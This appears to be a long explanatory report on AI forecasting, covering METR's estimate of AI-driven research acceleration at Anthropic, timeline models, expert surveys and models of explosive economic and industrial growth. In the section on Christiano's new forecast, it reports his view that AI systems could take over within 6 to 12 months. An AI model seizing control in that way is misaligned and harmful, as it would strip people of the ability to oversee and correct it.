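No available measurement is precise enough to tell 1.9 from 2.1. METR's confidence interval for the test scores runs from well below the threshold to well above it, and Ord's adjustment would put the company far short. The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to all of the acceleration or only to the part that AI causes. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, a total of 1.9 means AI alone accounts for 1.7, and the total would have to reach 2.25 before AI alone doubled the pace. Anthropic is being cautious in treating the threshold as crossed. A company that waited for statistical certainty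 would need many more months of data, and the threshold is meant to prompt preparations before progress gets much faster.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The next level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a sustained period in which a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as in 2024.

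The October figures are hard to place on this scale. An engineer who finished fewer than half of their three-hour tasks would not count as very capable. But a researcher can run many agents at once and discard the failures, and OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which is more than most engineers earn in a day. Together, the agents may well be as helpful as "High" requires, even though no single agent is dependable. "Critical" is much further off. A fivefold speed-up is well above the top of METR's range for Anthropic, and the agents are not superhuman researchers, since they fail most attempts at writing a standard piece of infrastructure code.

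### Choosing between the explanations

Progress in programming and mathematics has probably been faster than its 2023 trend. A straight line was not the best fit for three of Epoch AI's four measures, and METR's doubling time is about half that in the original study. Nobody has a long enough record of AI research judgment to tell whether it is also improving faster.

A series of one-off gains explains part of the change. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several causes for the jump in scores in the spring of 2026. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times larger. A jump in size brings future progress forward, but a company can't repeat it every few months. Another possibility was that models were learning general skills for working as agents, which would let the acceleration continue. Todd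 thought at the time that Anthropic's researchers were probably not yet productive enough to have caused the jump. METR's study is the main reason to think this had changed by October, and it led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner.

There is not yet enough data to tell whether the pace is steady at a new level or still rising. Detecting a rising pace requires comparing the slope in the first half of the year with the slope in the second. Each half has half as many models over half the time, so the statistical error of its slope is about 2.8 times as large as for the full year. METR's interval is already wide with 12 months of data, so a speed-up that grew from 1.5 to 2.5 during the year would be very difficult to distinguish from a constant speed-up of 2.

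Results from 2027 should be more informative. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the speed-up keeps growing as the models improve. If Anthropic's models get much better but its pace stays at about twice the old pace, the additional help from AI is only making up for harder problems and scarcer resources. If its pace reaches three or four times the old pace without a comparable increase in spending, the help from AI is outweighing diminishing returns.

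## What forecasters predict and how their models work

Forecasters have put dates on milestones that would show whether the acceleration sustains itself. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that could take over all AI research, would probably arrive in 2027. In a survey that spring, the median expert had put human-level AI at around 2050. The difference in milestones explains only part of this gap of more than 20 years. The AI Futures Project fits a model of the feedback loop to the latest evidence, while the survey collects experts' own judgments.

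### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy is built around *effective compute*, which is the computing power in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A run with ten times the computing power and software ten times as efficient counts as 100 times as large. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) outlines how Davidson's model works:

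1. It starts with an estimate of the effective compute that human-level AI would need. The method comes from a 2020 report by Cotra, who estimated how much computing power it would take to train the human brain.
2. A further estimate sets the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them.
3. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the tasks in software and hardware research. The share it has taken over, together with the computing power for running AI and for experiments, determines how much research gets done.
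4. An equation with diminishing returns converts that research into better software, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks.

Much depends on the size of the gap, which nobody can measure until AI has crossed it. In an invented example, suppose the gap is 10,000-fold, and computing power and software efficiency each triple every year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year and crosses the gap in 4.2 years. If automated research made software improve 27-fold a year instead, the crossing would take 2.1 years. But if the gap were only 100-fold, the crossing would also take 2.1 years without any help from automation.

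With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. His central guess was that takeoff would last three years, and he thought a shorter one was about as likely as a longer one. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings. The AI Futures Project notes that the models' creators don't claim that either one handles the period after AI research is fully automated well, which is when an intelligence explosion would happen.

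### The AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, rebuilt the model behind the scenario and published the new version in December 2025. The new model uses the trend in METR's time horizon instead of the comparison with the brain, and tracks two skills, coding and research judgment, instead of a share of tasks.

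The model first predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive. The forecasters extend the time horizon trend and guess how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. They then adjust for slower growth in chips and staff, and for the help AI gives to research before then. They also assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before. They reason that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually shoot upward.

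Under Kokotajlo's settings, replacing this last assumption with a steady exponential delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date came back to 2030. He was equally unsure whether reliable work on one-month tasks would be enough for an Automated Coder or whether an AI would need to manage 100-year tasks. Those two thresholds are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling.

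The next stage, from the Automated Coder to the SAR, depends on research judgment. Automated coding speeds up experiments only until the company runs short of chips for them. After that, progress comes mainly from choosing better experiments and learning more from each one. This stage is therefore short if AI already has fairly good judgment when it masters coding, or if its judgment improves quickly.

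In the final stage, AI does all the research, and the forecasters ask whether the loop accelerates. They track how many times faster AI makes software research, and whether each doubling of that multiple takes less time than the last. To isolate the effect of judgment, they leave out extra chips and better coding. Whether the loop accelerates then depends on three estimates: how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than the median researcher's, how quickly AI judgment improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

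In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so judgment alone does not produce an explosion. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In 17% of simulations, each takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last, which was the central assumption behind *AI 2027*. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take 17 months at a ratio of 0.7 and 45 months at 1.2. In the full model, a growing supply of chips speeds up both cases.

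Most of the difference between 0.7 and 1.2 comes from the estimate of how quickly AI's research judgment improves. The forecasters had no direct measurements of this, so they based the estimate on how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. The model's predicted takeoff is too fast if research judgment is harder to learn than those skills, and too slow if research judgment is easier.

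Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model to estimate a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his overall forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo called the model the best available, but he did not trust it very much on dates and trusted it even less on takeoff.

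The choice of equations mattered more than new evidence did. With Lifland's median settings, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder, an earlier and slightly more demanding version of the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project explains the five years as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how fast time horizons grow | 1 year |
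| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| A limited supply of computing power for experiments | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from correcting mistakes in the old model. That model did not properly account for diminishing returns, and it contained a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime.

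### What experts say when asked

Surveys avoid this kind of error, but their results depend heavily on wording. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. A machine that could do every task better could presumably do every job, so the respondents probably didn't have a settled view of both dates. Their answers also differed greatly depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year in which it would reach a given probability.

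A predicted date for human-level AI also gives little information about what would follow. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked how likely it is that the rate of AI progress would more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. The question is a good one because people who disagree about the date can still answer it. The sample was only eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events), so it can't represent the views of AI researchers in general.

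The Institute's much larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But the experts disagree widely. Differences between them account for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

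LEAP gave its panelists three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid", which people have often misread as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) corrected the wording to say that the 23% is a predicted share of panelists.

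Under the two readings, the same answer can reflect very different beliefs. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would an expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel agrees on it.

Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes another 2026 study that used three scenarios for 2030. Ezra Karger, an economist who also works on LEAP, and his colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The groups gave fairly similar answers, though superforecasters leaned toward slower progress. People within each group disagreed strongly.

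The figure of 2050 comes from a LEAP survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines human-level AI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor. Respondents estimated how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when this will happen if it does.

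The median expert gave the event an 80% probability, and the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. These dates assume that the event happens. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the date with even odds is some years after 2050.

The same survey has a question closer to the singularity claim, which uses the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The panel therefore takes seriously the possibility of a change as large as the rise of humans by 2040, even though its typical member expects human-level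 AI around mid-century. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average expected level rose by 0.2 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for superintelligence to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later. They explained this in a note added after many readers took the scenario as a prediction for 2027. AI could arrive much later than expected but not much earlier, and this long tail of late dates makes the median later than the most likely year. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028 when the scenario came out. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which leaves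 a one-in-five chance of something faster.

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), published alongside the scenario, gave overall medians for a superhuman coder that ranged from 2028 to 2033. Since then, the two forecasters who have published most regularly have moved their dates later and then earlier again:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
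| April 2025 | 2028, intelligence explosion | 2030, superhuman coder |
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029, Automated Coder | 2032, Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028, Automated Coder | Mid-2030, Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027, Automated Coder | January 2030, Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | 2027, SAR | 2027, SAR |

The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The final revision is larger than it looks because the SAR is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder.

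Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a simpler way to predict the Automated Coder in August. It uses *uplift*, the number of times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If its doubling time is *d* months, then

months until the Automated Coder = *d* × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

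Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The inputs are uncertain, and changing them can move the date considerably. With a current uplift of only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study of programmers, it would arrive in spring 2029. With an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of three and a half months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after a correction, it would arrive in November 2027.

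Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue growth all gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident, but their ranges were still very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. All these forecasts assume that companies move as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or new regulation would make the dates later.

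Then METR published its study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from it that AI alone was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All the forecasters now expected a SAR in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

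They reached the new date by several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
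| Running the AI Futures Model and keeping only the simulations that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and is the least convincing. The forecasters ran their model many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI's contribution was close to METR's figure. Very few runs of the original model would have come out that high. The actual outcome may have been one the model considered unlikely, or the model may be wrong about how AI speeds up research. If the model is wrong, the surviving runs match METR's figure for the wrong reasons and would be a poor guide to the following year. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

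The method is also sensitive to METR's figure. Rodriguez reported a total speed-up of 1.4 for scores that allow for a one-off jump. If that figure is right and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's own contribution is only about 1.3, and the filter would keep a different set of simulations. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

The simpler extrapolations are harder to dismiss. The one for research judgment reaches the SAR by the end of 2027 even without assuming any acceleration beyond the recent pace. It does assume that an AI's judgment can be placed on a scale of human researchers and that the recent pace will last another year. Mowshowitz, who found METR's result unsurprising, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under half. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only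 a realistic possibility.

### Christiano's new forecast

Christiano's change has attracted even more attention, because he was for years the best-known advocate of "slow" takeoff. In November he gave three days of talks, which Mowshowitz's *AI #196* calls his Hinton lectures, and an interview to Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said in the interview that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until security and alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) are in much better shape.

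Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "a reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. He sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking in a personal capacity. The magazine describes the view that an overthrow could happen by May as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks.

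His dates have certainly moved. Whether his view of takeoff has changed depends on which part you consider. He had expected mediocre self-improvers to come before great ones. Coding agents that somewhat speed up a company's research fit that description, so a forecast of very rapid progress from here is consistent with his earlier expectation.

Christiano's claim that weaker AI would transform the world first is more doubtful. Under his test, a takeoff is slow only if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If output grew by around 3% a year for the first three years, it would have to grow by 83% in the fourth. So if AI became powerful enough to overturn the economy in 2027, takeoff would almost certainly count as fast. Christiano had given a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He could now believe that one is coming without having abandoned the reasoning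 that made it seem less likely.

### Forecasters who expect it to take longer

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027* but disagreed with its conclusion. FutureSearch (2025) says it expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. It also points to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who defended much longer timelines on Patel's podcast in October 2025. Asked about the bottlenecks, he answered, "Actually making it work." He was concerned about coding agents, which have improved a great deal since.

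Alexander's own forecast is later than the scenario he helped write. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He is unsure whether research would stall for lack of computing power or go "vertical", because nobody has seen what happens when a company has far more AI talent than chips.

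He separately forecasts the time between AI being able to do 90% of these jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Adding his middle estimates for the two steps gives a date in the mid-2040s.

Arguments for dates well past mid-century rest more on doubt about all models than on any particular model. Alexander assigns some probability to such dates in case he is fundamentally wrong, and because some thoughtful people expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance, for the same reason, that human-level AI would still not exist in 2050.

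### Who has been right so far

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress over the past two years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and Todd also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when a company leader predicted something within six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

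LEAP's short-term forecasts have proved inaccurate. In a survey that ended on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the test is small. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three.

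The spring survey had a similar problem. Experts expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The Institute also found that experts did not expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks until 2030. Together, the two forecasts imply that the time horizon would start doubling about every three years, after doubling every few months. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it would have had to be very abrupt.

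Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems, about a year after the paper appeared.

Specialists who study AI full-time have made the same mistake. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt moved his AGI dates later because progress that year had not been unusually fast. He thought full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a large breakthrough. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 on January 14. The following month, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's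 *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

*AI 2027* is the main exception, since most of its measurable predictions were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised the figure to 75%, and in August to a range of 70% to 90%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

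Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, and that AI had given researchers only 17% of the speed-up the scenario predicted. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that AI companies' revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it. Naam finds that the length of research tasks AI can reliably do inside OpenAI has fallen further and further behind the scenario's projection. But Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario. If both are right, agents that still fail often are helping Anthropic more than the scenario predicted such agents would.

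Older forecasts based on computing power have held up better than most. Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds for 2028. But using the same approach, Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive by 2010, and Cotra in 2020 gave a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. The approach looks successful partly because people still quote the forecasts that held up.

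Almost all of this record concerns how quickly AI improved while people directed the research. No forecast of what happens once AI directs it can be checked yet, so a forecaster with a good record could still be wrong about that period.

### Agreement on dates, disagreement on takeoff

In November, several well-known forecasters moved toward short timelines within a few weeks. They were reacting to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. The report's most important evidence is still secret, and if its estimate is too high, everyone who relied on it is wrong in the same direction. Mother Jones adds that these forecasters belong to a small circle. Cotra, who said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, works at METR and is married to Christiano.

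The models overlap too. The AI Futures Model was originally built on METR's time horizons, and Kokotajlo's estimates of uplift draw on Anthropic's staff surveys and the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt. In February, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a model that METR summarized as predicting 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), it is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so agreement between the two would mostly confirm that the simplification left out nothing important. LEAP's panelists are more independent of this group, but their near-term forecasts have been worse.

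Forecasters who agree on when the SAR will arrive may still expect very different takeoffs. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the time from the SAR to superintelligence ranges from months to much longer, and in some runs the intelligence explosion stalls until the company gets more chips. Two forecasters could both name 2030 for the SAR, but if one expected superintelligence by the end of that year and the other expected it to take a decade of steady work, they would give a government very different advice.

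The relation between dates and takeoff speed is also in dispute. In the model, an early Automated Coder usually goes with a fast takeoff, because settings that make AI more helpful before full automation also make it more helpful afterward. Kokotajlo is not sure this is right, because if full automation comes late, companies will already have built up vast amounts of computing power, and the first AI to achieve it might improve extremely fast. On that view, a forecaster who moves the date ten years later should also expect less time to react once the takeoff begins.

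## How more capable AI would change the economy and the physical world

A superintelligent AI in a data center would change little outside it until people, or the AI itself, put its abilities to use. Suppose an AI company trains a model that can run warehouse machinery as well as a person. An equipment maker then has to turn the model into a product by adding sensors, testing its safety and setting a price. Warehouse owners have to buy the product and reorganize their buildings and staff around it, and that reorganization often produces most of the gain. If the whole industry wants the new machines, other companies have to build them, along with the chips and power stations they need.

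Automated AI research directly speeds up only the invention at the start of this chain. The later steps depend on customers, managers, regulators and builders. People who expect explosive economic growth think AI will take over most of the work in those steps too, while people who expect slow change think some of it will continue at its old pace.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count. At 3% a year, roughly today's rate, output doubles in about 23 years and grows by a third in a decade. At 30%, it doubles in 2.6 years and grows almost 14-fold in a decade.

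### Labor that companies can copy

A company can buy more machines whenever it has the money, but a country can't quickly increase its number of workers. Without more people to run them, each extra machine adds less output than the last. AI that could do people's jobs would remove this limit, because companies could buy labor the way they buy machines.

One of Erdil and Besiroglu's models assumes no further technological progress. In it, the economy saves part of its output and spends the savings on machines and AI workers. Growth passes 30% a year if

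share of output saved ≥ (cost of an AI worker / $150,000)^0.7.

| Cost of enough AI to do one person's work | Share of output the economy must save |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 9% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $50,000 | 46% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

One analysis put the cost of the computing power for an AI worker at about $15,000, based on prices at the time and an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Western countries have often saved 20% of their output, and several East Asian countries much more, but if an AI worker needed ten times as much computing power, the economy would have to save everything it produced. Chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, so the same analysis would now give a cost of around $5,000.

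A bigger problem is that this price does not include a robot body. Nurses and electricians work with their hands, so the model applies to the whole economy only if robots are cheap too.

Technological progress strengthens the argument. For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 for the returns to research effort (*r*), far below the 1 needed for research to accelerate by itself. But if AI does the work, the economy can also double its workers and machines. Suppose this doubles output at a given level of technology, and doubling research effort eventually makes technology 25% better. Output then rises 2.5-fold, enough to more than double inputs in the next round, so growth speeds up. Growth would still speed up if shortages of land or other inputs meant that doubling workers and machines alone raised output only 1.7-fold.

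Epoch AI's GATE model combines this kind of economics with a forecast of how growing computing power lets AI take over tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They advise against confidence in that figure because it relies on economic models used far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### Whether growth has changed pace before

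A similar feedback may have operated for most of human history. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that a larger population has more ideas, and that the resulting better technology feeds a larger population. Growth should then speed up as the population rises, and estimates of world population suggest that it did for thousands of years. The feedback ended around 1900, when families in richer countries were having fewer children and extra output no longer led to extra people. AI could restart it, because companies can turn extra output into extra AI workers.

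Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, instead divides economic history into a few distinct growth modes. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became roughly 280 times faster at the first change and 60 times faster at the second. A third change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two cases are very weak grounds for such a forecast, and Hanson's own 2001 model of machine intelligence produced a smaller jump. Erdil and Besiroglu summarize that jump as a rise in growth from 4.3% a year to around 40%, about the rate at which computing capacity improves.

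The ancient data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. Researchers have to infer the world's population in 5000 BC from scattered remains and from guesses about how many people the land could support. For example, a population that reached 100 million after 4,000 years of growth doubled about every 930 years if it started at 5 million, but only about every 1,700 years if it started at 20 million. Errors of this size could make growth appear to change pace when it didn't, or hide a real change. They also weaken Kokotajlo's finding of a "fast takeoff" between 4000 and 3000 BC.

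The acceleration during the Industrial Revolution is much better documented, so growth has clearly changed pace at least once. However, Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers spread. He still thinks it quite possible that AI will raise the growth rate.

### Chips, factories and robots

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, add two feedback loops to the software loop. In one, AI designs better chips, which chipmakers have to work out how to make in existing factories. In the other, AI and robots produce more chips, which eventually requires new factories. Both are slower than improving software, but they could keep AI progress going if the software loop ran short of computing power.

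An industrial explosion would extend the last of these loops to the whole of industry. Forethought divides it into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, who become much more productive at physical tasks. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers and build more robots. With current technology, their number might double about once a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.
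3. Extremely small machines build things from the smallest parts up, and the amount of physical labor may double in days or weeks.

Forethought expects these changes to start after an intelligence explosion and to happen more slowly. Robot technology improves more slowly than AI algorithms, and a company can copy a model much faster than it can build a robot. However, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why the case for a self-reinforcing loop may be stronger in industry than in software. One plausible reason is that robot factories can build more robot factories without any new discoveries.

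In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates how fast the second stage could go. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. In his model, robots and chips replace the workers, and the same industries produce the robots and chips. He finds the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction time is included.

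Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. Building many more factories would also add little, since there would be no one to staff them. With robot workers, an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. The robots make up a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

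The start would be slower, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools to make them. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double after AI can do all human cognitive work. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. This makes Forethought's tenfold increase within a few years look optimistic for anything that uses a lot of power, though Forethought allows for new technology and Binder assumes none. Minerals would not seriously limit growth in his calculation, since mining is only about 1% of output. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

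Binder's result depends heavily on its starting assumption, which he says current AI is not close to meeting. The result also concerns physical output, not the value of everything people buy. Doubling the supply of steel and robots, for example, would not double the time doctors spend with patients.

Binder doubts that regulation could stop the process for long, because any state or country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbors. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise think that a lasting restriction would probably need worldwide coordination. Self-driving cars are only a partial test of Binder's argument. They still face resistance in some places even though they are safer than human drivers, but the rewards for allowing them are much smaller than the ones he describes.

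### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach a much lower forecast for the coming decades by treating tasks as dependent on one another. A task that AI can't do may hold back the whole economy, as it may hold back AI research.

They start with an extreme case. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of output, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

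(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

As before, σ measures how easily one task can make up for another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, but the answer changes a great deal with σ:

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | +0.7% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all paid work, a third of output | +14% | +50% | +238% |

With a σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by less than a fifth. The gain is this small partly because the assumption that "nothing else changes" in effect leaves the displaced workers idle. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks and raised output there by half, the total gain would be nearly 80%.

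Jones and Tonetti also differ from Binder on how easily workers can change jobs. Binder expects that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. The formula above, with 95% of the economy automated and nobody changing jobs, gives only a 3.6-fold increase. Binder's figure is more plausible for factory work that people can learn quickly than for surgery.

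In Jones and Tonetti's full model, workers can move, automation can spread, and higher output can pay for more research. They run it with two settings. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in US private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without any acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

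The feedback in the second setting is strong, with a growth exponent of about 2. A single equation with that exponent and the same starting growth would reach infinity in about 23 years. The full model takes about 40 years because growth can't explode until AI has taken over nearly all the weak links.

Even the first setting allows for dramatic change. In its central version, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, though this takes far more than a century. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth instead falls toward 0.5%, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. These three futures look the same for the next 75 years, so economic data would not show which one was coming.

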